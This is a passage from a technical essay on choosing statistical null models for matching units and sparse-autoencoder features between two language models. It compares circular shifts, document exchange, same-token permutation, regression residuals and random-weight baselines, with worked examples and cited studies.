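$$r = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{k\ge 1} \frac{\cos\theta_k}{k^2}$$

with random angles $\theta_k$. It equals 1 only if every angle is zero, which in practice never happens. The two lines thus get the lowest possible p-value from this test too.

Trimming a recording so that its two ends nearly match reduces the jump but doesn't guarantee a valid test. Yuan and Shou did this in a benchmark of ten simulated systems, with 15,000 pairs of unrelated series from each. Circular shifts, an improved form of phase randomisation, two methods that rejoin blocks of data, and a parametric test each exceeded the 5 percent error rate in at least one stationary system. The linear shift also did so with its approximate rule, and was the only test that never did when used with its conservative rule. Yuan and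 Shou designed four of the systems to challenge existing tests, so the benchmark shows that the other methods can fail but not how often they fail on ordinary data.

### Surrogates of sparse activations

Phase randomisation is a poor fit for language model features even when there is no drift. Yuan and Shou explain that the method is valid for a stationary Gaussian process, in which any set of values has a joint normal distribution. An SAE feature is not Gaussian, because it is zero on nearly every token and never negative.

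The feature with ten bursts of ten active tokens among 100,000 has values of 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A surrogate adds up thousands of waves with random phases, so its values are roughly normal. Nearly half of them are negative, and hardly any exceed 0.1 in size. The surrogate has faint noise across all 100,000 tokens instead of the feature's bursts.

Phase-randomised surrogates give the right variance, since for any two units the variance of the correlation over random phases equals its variance over all circular shifts. Only the shape of the distribution is wrong, which makes overlapping bursts look far too unlikely. Correcting the standard deviation and using a normal table has the same defect but takes much less computation.

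The iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform, an improved form of phase randomisation, also restores the original set of values, so the surrogate has as many zeros as the real feature. According to Yuan and Shou, it is valid only if the data are a stationary Gaussian process passed through an invertible function. An SAE sets every value below a threshold to zero, which is not invertible, so the condition fails even if the quantity before the threshold is Gaussian. More generally, *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that Fourier surrogates keep the power spectrum but lose higher-order structure. A burst of activity is largely higher-order structure.

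Wavelet randomisation describes a signal by local fluctuations at several scales, then permutes the fluctuations within each scale. In Harris's simulations it did better than phase randomisation, though it still gave many more false positives than the linear shift. For sparse data it has a drawback of its own, which is visible with the simplest wavelet and eight tokens. If only the first token is active, the sequence (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is an average of 1/8 plus one fluctuation at each of three scales, all of them touching the first token. Moving only the smallest fluctuation to the third pair of tokens gives

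$$\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 0,\ 0,\ \tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12,\ 0,\ 0\right)$$

The single activation is now three weaker ones and a negative value. A burst is preserved only if its fluctuations at all scales end up in the same place by chance.

### Held-out data and whitening

Harris's results show that whether cross-validation can rule out chance matches without a null depends on how the data are divided. A researcher could pick each unit's best match on one half of the data and report its correlation on the other half. But if trials are assigned to the halves at random, every held-out trial has close neighbours in the training data, so slow drifts that match by coincidence in one half also match in the other.

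The same thing happens with tokens. Suppose two unrelated features each have ten bursts, and one burst of the first lines up exactly with one burst of the second, so they share ten tokens. If a researcher assigns tokens to the halves at random, each half gets about five of the shared tokens and the correlation is about 0.1 in both, so the match seems to replicate. If the researcher assigns whole documents instead, all ten shared tokens land in the same half, and the correlation in the other half is close to zero. Splitting by document is therefore a reasonable safeguard for text if the documents are independent. Harris's contiguous trials were not independent, because a drift could last for most of a session and carry over from one part to the next.

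Another common remedy is whitening, which predicts each value from earlier ones and keeps only the prediction error. In Harris's simulations, predicting from only the previous value left some slow trends in place, and the standard test still gave too many false positives. This kind of prediction removes autocorrelation exactly only if the series is filtered random noise. Brain scan signals are fairly close to filtered noise, but the activity of single neurons often isn't.

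Bursts don't resemble filtered noise either. The best coefficient for our ten-burst feature is about 0.9, so whitening turns each burst of ten ones into a 1, nine values of 0.1 and then a −0.9. After whitening, bursts that partly overlap contribute almost nothing to the correlation, but two bursts that line up exactly contribute as much as before, so the correlation stays at about 0.1. Whitening could still be worth combining with a linear shift, because Harris says it can't raise that test's false positive rate.

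### Circular shifts in current studies

Circular shifts remain popular, but Ko and colleagues call their circular-shift null approximate because of the jump where the end of the recording is joined to the beginning. They also ran phase randomisation. For the brain rhythm they studied, it found a significant link in 10 people, compared with 11 for circular shifts. They don't treat this agreement as confirmation, since both methods assume that the end of the recording leads back to its beginning.

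In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026) used every possible circular shift to test whether dopamine release in monkeys follows slow swings in performance. In the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, release was higher during stretches of good performance in 24 of 38 recordings from one monkey and 9 of 17 from the other. They describe the full set of shifts as a valid null and don't discuss the wrap from the end of a session to its start. One monkey skipped trials only at the end of its sessions, so its performance had a trend at least there. If its dopamine readings also declined over a session for an unrelated reason, the shifts would underestimate how strongly the two could correlate by chance.

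The risk of a false positive is smaller here than in Harris's simulations. The swings Murray and colleagues could measure lasted roughly 20 to 60 trials, and each session had more than 600 successful trials, so there were many more independent stretches. Their choice of time window may matter as much as the wrap. They tried windows of 10 to 100 trials and kept the one with the largest significant difference. A valid test would repeat this search on each shifted replicate, but they did not do this.

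The wrap matters less in one study of memory. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025) recorded from ten people with epilepsy as they watched an episode of the television series *24*. They trained a neural network to recognise eight concepts from the recordings, such as the main character, then tested it while the participants recalled the episode. As a control, they shifted the neural data against the film 100 times and trained new networks each time. All 100 did worse than the networks trained on unshifted data. They did not shift the recall data, so a drift during the film could help the original network only if it was also informative about what people later recalled.

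Ding and colleagues call this control conservative because events in the film repeat and correlate with each other. A shifted scene may land on another scene with the same character, which preserves part of the relationship. Place cells, which are neurons active when an animal is in a particular location, can present the same problem when the animal runs laps at a steady pace. A shift by one whole lap puts every burst of activity back at its original location, so the shifted data score about as high as the real data. Researchers testing for a response to place should therefore avoid whole-lap shifts, but researchers who want to discount position in a text need the equivalent, which is to shift by whole sequences.

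### How far the results carry over to text

The highest error rates come from recordings with very little independent information. Harris's neurons made about two slow changes per session, and ten neurons together could fit almost any slow behavioural variable. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes testing as relatively easy with 20 or more independent trials, but a large number of trials as generally a luxury. Text collections nearly always have many documents to use as trials, and our example collection of 5 million tokens has about 4,900.

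A circular shift across the whole stack of documents joins the end of the last document to the start of the first. The stack already has thousands of boundaries between unrelated documents, so one more makes practically no difference. The neuroscience results are still relevant in two situations. A collection sorted by date or source behaves like a single long recording with a trend, and a study of a rare language or topic may have only a handful of relevant documents, which provide little more independent information than a few recording sessions.

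Trends along the context are a more serious concern, because they recur in every document and more text doesn't average them out. Suppose two units share only a linear rise from the start of each 1,024-token document to its end, which accounts for 1 percent of each unit's variance, and the rest is independent noise. Their correlation is then 0.01. Circularly shifting one unit within every document by a fraction $s$ of its length multiplies this correlation by $1 - 6s(1-s)$, as it did for the two rising signals. With 5 million tokens, the noise in each correlation is only about 0.0004, so only shifts of a few tokens in either direction can match the real score. The p-value is about 0.01, and it falls towards the minimum of about 0.001 with a larger trend or more text. A jump that occurred once in Harris's sessions now occurs at the same offset in all 4,900 documents.

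A linear shift within each document would handle this example correctly. Cutting 19 tokens from each end of the first network's documents also removes the outsized activations at the first token, and discards less than 4 percent of the data. But a curved trend can still favour the unshifted alignment, and there are too few shifts for a search. Even if the researcher cut almost the whole document, $N$ could not exceed 511, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.002. Exchanging whole documents avoids both problems.

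The pseudosession method also has a direct counterpart, because researchers choose the text a language model reads. They can draw a new set of documents by the same rule as the original set, run the second network on it, and pair its activations with the first network's activations on the original documents. Meijer did something similar by taking price histories from other dates. Each replicate then contains new text, and no documents remain in their original pairing. This requires another pass of the second network over a full-sized collection for every replicate, whereas document exchange reuses activations the researchers already have.

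## Baselines that keep the two networks on the same input

Shuffling tokens, exchanging documents, shifting sequences and drawing new text all pair the two networks' activations on different inputs, so each of these nulls tests some form of independence. Two units that both respond to the word "the" are not independent, so any such test should reject independence for them, even if it accounts fully for autocorrelation.

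Suppose a unit in one network is active on "the", which makes up 5 percent of tokens, and a unit in the other is active on "the", "a" and "an", which together make up 8 percent. If both take the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise, their correlation is 0.78. Exchanging documents brings the correlation close to zero, so the p-value is as low as the number of replicates allows. That result is correct, but we can infer little from it about what the networks learned. A language model starts by turning every occurrence of a token into the same vector, called its embedding. Even a network with random weights will therefore have units whose activations on "the" differ from their activations on other words.

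Rejecting independence shows that two units share something, but not that training produced the same feature in both networks. Testing that requires a baseline that keeps row $t$ of both matrices on the same token and randomises something else, such as the pairing of features, the weights or the text.

### Shuffling which features are paired

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, shuffle the pairing. They ask whether the features of two SAEs have a similar spatial arrangement, so that, for example, the directions for "king" and "queen" are related in the same way in both. Their procedure has four steps:

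1. Match each feature in one SAE with the most correlated feature in the other, using 22,500 tokens for Gemma models and 30,000 for Pythia models.
2. Discard features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five top tokens, and pairs that use the same partner twice. About 20 percent of pairs typically remain.
3. Stack the decoder directions ($\mathbf{d}_i$ in the SAE formula) into two matrices, with the two features of each pair on the same row, and compute a similarity score that ignores rotation.
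4. Compare this score with the scores of random pairings of the same features.

Their main score, SVCCA, reduces each matrix to the directions along which it varies most, then averages the correlations between the combinations of those directions that align best across the two matrices. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70 for the matched pairs and averaged 0.009 over ten random pairings.

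This is strong evidence that the matches carry information about geometry. But the test takes the matches as given and never compares their activation correlations with chance. The set could easily score higher than random pairings even if many individual matches were wrong. Lan and colleagues also report that a set of pairs with a fairly high average activation correlation, such as 0.6, can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

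Rare features could produce bad matches by chance. Suppose that each of 16,384 features is active on just one of 22,500 tokens, chosen at random. A given feature then has a 52 percent chance of sharing its token with at least one candidate, which gives a correlation of exactly 1. Requiring a shared top token would not remove this pair if the top tokens came from the same text.

The filter also means that matched pairs share vocabulary, which random pairs usually don't. In a further test, Lan and colleagues make a fairer comparison by re-pairing features only within a category of meaning. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against an average of 0.15 after shuffling. In two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, with a p-value of 0.07. Even here, the networks may look similar only because each has a feature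 for the same word.

### Networks with random weights

To find out how much training contributes to a best-match score, a researcher can repeat the search on untrained networks. The researcher gives both networks random weights from different seeds, runs them on the same text, trains new SAEs if the units are features, and finds the best matches again. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with these shows what training adds beyond the architecture and the tokenizer. Ranking a trained pair of networks among many random pairs can test whether training changes the score, but not whether the units are independent.

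The reference score can be very high. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) computed linear CKA between the first layers of image networks. Two networks randomised by adding noise to every weight scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. Images that resemble each other at the input still resemble each other after a random layer, so both random networks preserve the same similarities.

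The closest evidence for language models comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model then described each feature, and they scored how well the description identified the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the randomised models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector instead of a consistent embedding. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

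The features differed, though. In random networks they tended to be active on one token or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they covered more tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues scored features one at a time instead of matching them between networks, but their results suggest that a search between two random networks would find good matches for single-word features and few for more abstract ones.

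*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found much less in untrained models when it searched their raw dimensions without an SAE. None of 175 candidate features reached the required score in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. The average score was still above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between embeddings that survive the random weights. A random-network baseline may therefore be much lower for neurons than for SAE features.

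Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs from a randomised copy. Geometric similarity was very low, and only about 1 percent of feature pairs passed the filters. A fairer benchmark for that figure than the usual 20 percent is the 2 to 4 percent that passed in other comparisons using SAEs they trained themselves. Pairing a trained network with a random one also doesn't measure what two random networks have in common, which is the more relevant baseline for a match between two trained networks.

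Much depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of trained image networks with networks randomised in two ways. In the third block of layers, all 50 trained pairs had significantly higher CKA than networks with shuffled weights, but none had significantly higher CKA than networks with large amounts of noise added. For language models, the most important decision is what to do with the embeddings:

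| What the researcher randomises | What the two networks still have in common |
|---|---|
| All weights, including embeddings | Token identity, position and architecture |
| All weights except embeddings | The same, plus learned similarities between tokens |
| The embedding vector at every single occurrence, separately for each network | Position and architecture |
| Only the SAE | Everything the networks learned |

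### Random dictionaries and rotations

Randomising only the SAE tests whether a match depends on the directions the SAE learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. The encoder determines when each feature is active. In a third version, the decoder directions could move only slightly. These versions scored close to fully trained SAEs on the quality of automatic descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

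Such scores therefore can't show that the network itself uses a matched feature. A researcher could freeze random encoders for both networks and repeat the best-match search. If the scores barely fell, the matches would reflect similar activations in the two networks more than anything the SAEs had learned.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Two SAEs could therefore agree well on common features and both miss most of the rest.

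Training two dictionaries jointly adds another source of agreement. *SharedSAE* compares methods that give several language models one common set of features. The earlier method SPARC had the highest correlations between models when the active features were selected jointly for all the models, but SharedSAE did better when they were selected separately for each model. Joint selection itself makes features active together, so a random-network baseline would need to use it too.

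The random-rotation baseline that Gurnee and colleagues subtract from their correlations also keeps the inputs aligned. They multiply the activations of each layer's neurons by a random matrix and search the resulting mixtures of neurons for the best match. This tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions do, but it does not discount a shared response to a word. If one of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance responds to "the", the mixture closest to it typically correlates with it at only about 0.06. That neuron and an identically responding one in the other network would therefore have an excess correlation of about 0.94 and count as universal. Rotation makes sense for neurons because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, has no such preferred directions, and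 *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that its axes in networks with different seeds behave like random rotations of each other.

### The same scrambled text

Another approach is to keep the trained networks but shuffle the words in the text. The researcher gives the same shuffled text to both networks and measures the correlation of each matched pair again. If a pair has a correlation of 0.8 on both ordinary and shuffled text, the match can be explained without grammar or meaning beyond that of individual words. If the correlation falls to 0.2 on shuffled text, the match depended on natural context.

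*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) suggests that many features would keep their scores if both networks read the same shuffled text. When word order was shuffled in sentences from several languages, most features associated with a particular language remained associated with it, and how often and how selectively they were active hardly changed. The paper concludes that these features mainly reflect which tokens are present. If so, two networks' features for French would match about as well on scrambled French as on normal French.

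Whole-layer similarity depends on the input being natural language. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models by checking whether they agree on which sentences are close together. Agreement fell for lists of words without sentence structure and for jabberwocky, which keeps the structure but replaces the words with invented ones. They also tested changes in meaning by giving ordinary sentences to one model and altered ones to the other. This works because they average activations over each sentence. A search for matching units compares activations token by token, so both networks have to receive the same altered text for the rows to line up.

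Scrambling removes natural context, but both networks still receive the same preceding words. Two neurons that are active after a comma will therefore still agree on scrambled text, although they respond to context. Scrambling also removes a document's topic if words are reordered across the whole collection, but not if they are reordered only within the document. Luo and colleagues built control text by joining unrelated sentences, which keeps grammar but not topic.

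Scrambled text is also unlike the text the networks were trained on. A unit that tracks the subject of a sentence might behave erratically when there is no sentence, and two networks could differ on scrambled text even if they agree on all ordinary text. A fall in correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a shared contextual feature than it appears.

### Permuting among occurrences of the same token

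A conditional null avoids unnatural text. With it, we test whether two units are independent given the token, rather than independent overall.

Harris and Miller (2023) set out the principle in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*. In one of their examples, a subject presses a button after seeing a stimulus and gets a reward. The stimulus appears only once the subject has stopped pressing for a randomly chosen interval. To test whether the subject can see the stimulus, they redraw each interval from the values that would have produced the same presses and rewards. Shuffling the stimulus times would test whether the stimuli are independent of all the subject's presses, which is false by design. In simulations, the test with redrawn intervals rejected the null hypothesis in 48 and 45 of 1,000 runs for two strategies that ignored the stimulus, and in 997 of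 1,000 for a strategy that used it.

For language models, the token can take the place of the presses and rewards:

1. Label each row with its token.
2. For each token separately, put the second network's rows for that token in a random order. Use the same order for every unit.
3. Compute the best-match scores again and repeat.

Every "the" in one network is now paired with a "the" in the other, usually from a different context. With $w$ for the token, the covariance of two units splits into two parts:

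$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid w],\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid w]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x,y\mid w)\big]$$

The replicates keep the correlation that comes from the units' average activations on each token and destroy the correlation that comes from context. Two units that are active on every "the" and nowhere else have a correlation of 1 in all replicates, so their p-value is 1.

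Suppose that the word "bank" occurs 1,000 times, and that two units are active on the same 400 occurrences, all about finance. Their correlation is 1. In the replicates, about 160 active occurrences coincide, so the correlation is about 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two units that are active on unrelated sets of 400 occurrences also have a correlation of about 0.40 before any permutation. A token shuffle would count both pairs as matches, but same-token permutation counts only the first.

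Harris and Miller's test is exact because experimenters know how they drew the intervals. Researchers comparing activations have no such known random draw, so permuting activations among occurrences of the same token is exact only if those occurrences are exchangeable. They are not exchangeable if activations depend on position, for example. To account for position, researchers can permute only among occurrences of the same token at similar positions, with the first tokens of sequences in a separate group.

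A conditional test can hold more fixed, such as the previous token, which would discount similarity between two neurons that both respond to a preceding comma. But holding all of the text so far fixed would leave nothing to permute, because a language model normally computes each activation from that text with no randomness. The test can therefore only discount the properties of the text that the researcher lists. It also can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture, because attention in an untrained network already mixes in information from earlier tokens. To separate them, the researcher would have to run the conditional test on random networks as well.

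### Rare tokens

Tokens with few occurrences make the test too strict, as very small groups do in document exchange. If a token occurs $m$ times, the replicates keep on average $1/m$ of the covariance due to context. A feature that is active on two of a token's five occurrences can't get a p-value below 1/10, even if its partner is active on the same two. A feature that is active on every occurrence of a rare name always gets a p-value of 1, because its activity carries no information beyond the token.

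Using more text helps because more of the vocabulary then occurs at least twice. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the token of rank $r$ is $r$ times rarer than the most common one. In a collection of 5 million tokens, even the rarest would be expected to occur about nine times. In a sample of 22,500 tokens, only about the 1,000 most common would be expected to occur at least twice.

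Merging rare tokens into groups, such as all surnames, gives each row more possible partners. But two units that respond to the same surname will then lose their agreement in the replicates and count as a match, a result the test was meant to prevent. Leaving rare tokens out of the score avoids this error but leaves features that depend on them untested.

### Removing token effects by regression

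Same-token permutation scatters neighbouring rows, so, like the token shuffle, it is too lenient for slowly varying units. Shifts keep neighbouring rows together, but shifting raw activations pairs one network's activations for "the" with the other network's activations for different words, which is the problem same-token permutation was meant to solve.

*Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026) tests whether one time series, such as a market's stock returns, predicts another after controlling for other variables. The test regresses both series on the control variables and circularly shifts one set of residuals against the other. Shifting the raw series would also break its relation to the control variables, which the null hypothesis leaves intact, so the test would reject the null too often. In one of the paper's applications, the p-value was 0.0175 with residuals and roughly a third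 of that with the raw series.

For activations, the controls are token and position:

$$x_t = \mu_{w(t)} + \nu_{p(t)} + e_t$$

Here $\mu_{w(t)}$ is the unit's effect for the token at row $t$, $\nu_{p(t)}$ is its effect for the position, and $e_t$ is the residual. The researcher fits this equation to every unit in both networks, computes the best-match scores from the residuals, and builds replicates by exchanging or shifting whole documents of residuals. Suppose two units are each 1 on "the" and 0 on other tokens, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their raw correlation is about 0.54, but their residuals have a correlation close to zero in both the real data and the replicates, so the pair no longer looks like a match.

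Cui and colleagues apply the same idea to scores for whole layers. They compute a matrix $K^0$ of similarities between every pair of inputs, and a matrix $K$ of similarities between the layer's activations on those inputs. They then subtract the part of $K$ that is proportional to $K^0$:

$$\tilde{K} = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

Computing CKA from the remainders lowered the score of the two random image networks from 0.99 to 0.43, and that of the trained and fine-tuned pair from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair now scores higher, as it should. The correction also helped on text. A multilingual model fine-tuned on a language closer to English should stay more similar to the original model. The rank correlation between this similarity and closeness to English was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 after the correction.

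This correction assumes that input similarity has a linear effect. Adding higher powers of $K^0$ barely improved the fit in a trained image network, but Cui and colleagues found the correction most useful in shallow layers. In their deepest blocks, neither the original nor the corrected scores separated trained pairs from random ones. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead, which helped in deeper blocks but discarded whatever the earlier layers had computed.

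### What regression leaves behind

Small errors in the regression matter when there is a lot of text. Suppose that token effects make up half of the variance of two units and are identical in both, and that the regression misses a tenth of this shared variance. The residuals then have a correlation of about 0.09. With 5 million tokens and a tenth of the residual variance between documents, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is about 0.0015, so the residual correlation is about 60 standard deviations above zero.

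A regression can miss this much if it uses a few properties of each word instead of a separate effect for every token, or if a unit's response to a word changes with position. The size of the residual correlation is therefore more informative than its p-value. Tokens that occur only once leave no residual, so they don't contribute to the score.

Two units' residuals can also be large on the same rows without agreeing in sign. Suppose the two units are active on unrelated sets of 400 occurrences of "bank" and silent everywhere else. Their residuals are zero except on the 1,000 rows for "bank", where they vary independently. Their correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. When the researcher exchanges documents, the rows for "bank" rarely line up, and the correlation is exactly zero in about four-fifths of replicates. Nearly half of these unrelated pairs would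 therefore have a higher correlation than practically every replicate. Same-token permutation handles this case correctly because it always pairs "bank" with "bank".

Random signs can handle both autocorrelation and this coincidence in size. The researcher leaves all rows in place and multiplies the second network's residuals on each document by 1 or −1 at random, using the same sign for every unit. This preserves bursts and drifts within documents and keeps the two networks' residuals on "bank" paired. If the two units agree in context, most documents contribute positively to their correlation, and random signs cancel much of it. If they are unrelated, the contributions already have mixed signs, so the replicates have about the same spread as the real correlation. This is a form of the wild bootstrap, and it is approximately valid only when there are many documents. If two features have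 nonzero residuals together in just three documents, there are only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value can't fall much below 1/8.

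## Choosing and running a null for best-match scores

If the replicates preserve some kind of agreement between two networks, that agreement can't count towards a match. Choosing a null therefore means deciding which kinds of agreement to discount. For example, a researcher who wants to discount a shared response to position needs replicates in which that response still lines up.

### What each null keeps

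The next table compares six nulls. For firing rate, co-firing (which units are active together), autocorrelation and bursts, "kept" means the second network's units still have the property after the reordering. For position, document source and token identity, "kept" means two units responding to the property still agree. The table assumes documents of equal length in random order. The block shuffle moves blocks of 128 tokens anywhere in the collection, and the circular shift slides the whole stack of documents.

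| Null | Firing rate | Co-firing | Autocorrelation | Bursts | Position | Document source | Token identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle, joint | kept | kept | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |
| Token shuffle, per unit | kept | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |
| Block shuffle | kept | kept | partly kept | partly kept | partly kept | destroyed | destroyed |
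| Document exchange | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | destroyed | destroyed |
| Circular shift | kept | kept | kept | kept | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |
| Same-token permutation | kept | kept | partly kept | partly kept | partly kept | partly kept | kept |

Small changes to a null can change its row in the table. Exchanging documents only within a source preserves document source, and shifting by whole documents preserves position. A guard band changes no entries, because it only excludes offsets that leave the networks nearly aligned. Same-token permutation has many partial entries because tokens carry information about the other properties. For example, curly brackets are more common in code, and topical words come in bursts.

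### Four matched pairs

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each, including 100 of code and 10 of prose about astronomy. Four units in one network each have an exact counterpart in the other, so all four pairs have a correlation of 1. The first pair is active only on the first token of each document, the second on every "the", the third on every code token, and the fourth on every token of the astronomy documents. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of broadly these kinds in GPT-2.

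The next table gives the approximate mean correlation of each pair in the replicates. For same-token permutation, we assume that half the tokens in code and a tenth of those in the astronomy documents occur nowhere else. We also assume that documents begin with common words.

| Null | First token | "the" | Code | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle, joint or per unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
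| Block shuffle | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document exchange | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document exchange within a source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circular shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same-token permutation | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Where the null mean is 1, every replicate ties with the real data, so the p-value is 1. Everywhere else, the real pair scores higher than the null, even where the null mean is 0.47, because the replicates vary little around their mean.

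The first-token units beat both token shuffles, the block shuffle and same-token permutation. They also beat the circular shift, with a p-value of about 0.001, because only one offset in 1,024 realigns them. But they share only a response to position, as document exchange correctly shows. Same-token permutation would show this too if every document opened with the same start marker.

The match between the two detectors for "the" scores higher than every null except same-token permutation. This supports the claim that both units respond to the text, but the current word explains all of their agreement. Networks with random weights can also contain units like these, so the match is not evidence that training produced them.

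For the code units, only exchange within a source removes the match. Both networks distinguish code from prose, but we can't claim anything more specific.

The astronomy units score above all the nulls, so they share a response to something the ten documents have in common beyond position, source and individual words. That could be the topic, an author or a website. The match does not depend on particular passages, since exchanging the astronomy documents only with each other would leave the correlation at 1.

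### Measuring the units first

For two identical units, the mean correlation in the replicates equals the share of the unit's variance that the kept properties explain. Gurnee and colleagues used this share for another purpose, to test explanations of what a neuron responds to. For a yes-or-no label $y$ that is true of a fraction $\beta$ of tokens, the share of the variance of a unit's activations $v$ that it explains is

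$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. If $y$ marks code, this is 1 for the code unit, because its activations don't vary within code or within prose. Computing such shares for source, position and token identity shows which of them could produce a high score on its own.

The answer probably changes with depth. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found single-word neurons mainly in the first two layers and position neurons in the first three. Neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6.

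Autocorrelation needs its own measurement. For each unit, the researcher measures the autocorrelation $\rho_x(k)$ within documents and uses it twice in the variance formula:

$$B_x = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)\rho_x(k)^2$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true variance of a chance correlation between two units is at most $\sqrt{B_x B_y}$ times the variance under a token shuffle. Bounding all 268 million pairs between two networks of 16,384 units each therefore takes only 32,768 values of $B$, one per unit. For autocorrelations of $0.9^k$ and $0.5^k$, the bound is 4.0 and the true factor is 2.6. Cagnetta and Acevedo's layer-wide sum is a quicker way to find layers that need care, but averaging over a layer can hide a few very slow units.

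### When a token shuffle is good enough

A token shuffle is a reasonable choice if the rows are independent, as they are when each row is a separate document. It also works if $B_x$ is very close to 1 for every unit in one of the networks and the aim is only to show that units share something. The larger the search, the closer $B_x$ must be to 1. If the true variance of the chance correlations is 10 percent larger than their variance under the shuffle, a single test at the 5 percent level has an error rate of about 6 percent. For a search over 16,384 independent candidates, the error rate is about 12 percent, even if the chance correlations are normally distributed.

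A high cutoff such as 0.5 also gives some protection in a large collection, but less for units active in few documents. Suppose the collection has 1,000 documents and the second network has 1,000 topic units, each active throughout 10 documents chosen at random. About four of these units will share two documents with the first network's astronomy unit, which gives a correlation of 0.19. A token shuffle would predict a best match of about 0.003.

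The number of documents in which a unit is active is therefore more informative than its number of active tokens. *SharedSAE* requires both features in a match to be active at least 10 times, but all 10 activations could come from one burst. The problem is much smaller when the dictionary's features are common. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features on a tiny language model trained on children's stories (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, 2026). Every feature was active in at least 435 of the 768 text samples they used for each topic.

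### The full procedure

1. Fix the claim. Write down the score, the kinds of agreement that will not count as a match, and the minimum activity a unit needs.
2. Choose a null that keeps those kinds of agreement along with the units' autocorrelation and bursts. Remove duplicates and padding, and cut the documents to equal length if the null requires it.
3. Correlate every unit in the first network with every candidate in the second, and record each unit's best-match score $s_i$. Include the tokens on which either unit is zero.
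4. Draw one random reordering and apply it to every unit in the second network, in every layer included in the search.
5. Recompute all the correlations and take each unit's maximum again. Call the result $s_i^{(k)}$ for replicate $k$. The best partner will usually be a different unit.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are $K$ replicates.
7. For each unit, report the p-value, calculated as in any permutation test, and the excess over the null mean:

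$$\Delta_i = s_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_i^{(k)}$$

In step 3, dropping the zeros would hide cases where a feature is active in one model and inactive in the other. *SharedSAE* keeps the zeros because these cases are real differences between the models.

Steps 4 to 6 apply to units the procedure that Gröger and colleagues, You and colleagues and Waehner and colleagues used for layers.

With millions of tokens, a unit can have the lowest possible p-value and an excess of only 0.01, so a low p-value doesn't imply a large excess. Waehner and colleagues preferred the excess to the rescaled score of Gröger and colleagues because it needs no significance level and because averaging several excesses gives the excess of the average score. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the excess returned to zero for unrelated networks under every similarity measure they tried. Z-scores were sometimes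 unreliable when the null distribution was skewed, which is common for rare features.

The excess matters even more for scores with a baseline above zero. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how similar two features' activations $x_t$ and $y_t$ are without subtracting their averages. For documents of equal length, their measure is

$$\frac{\sum_t x_t\, y_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2}}$$

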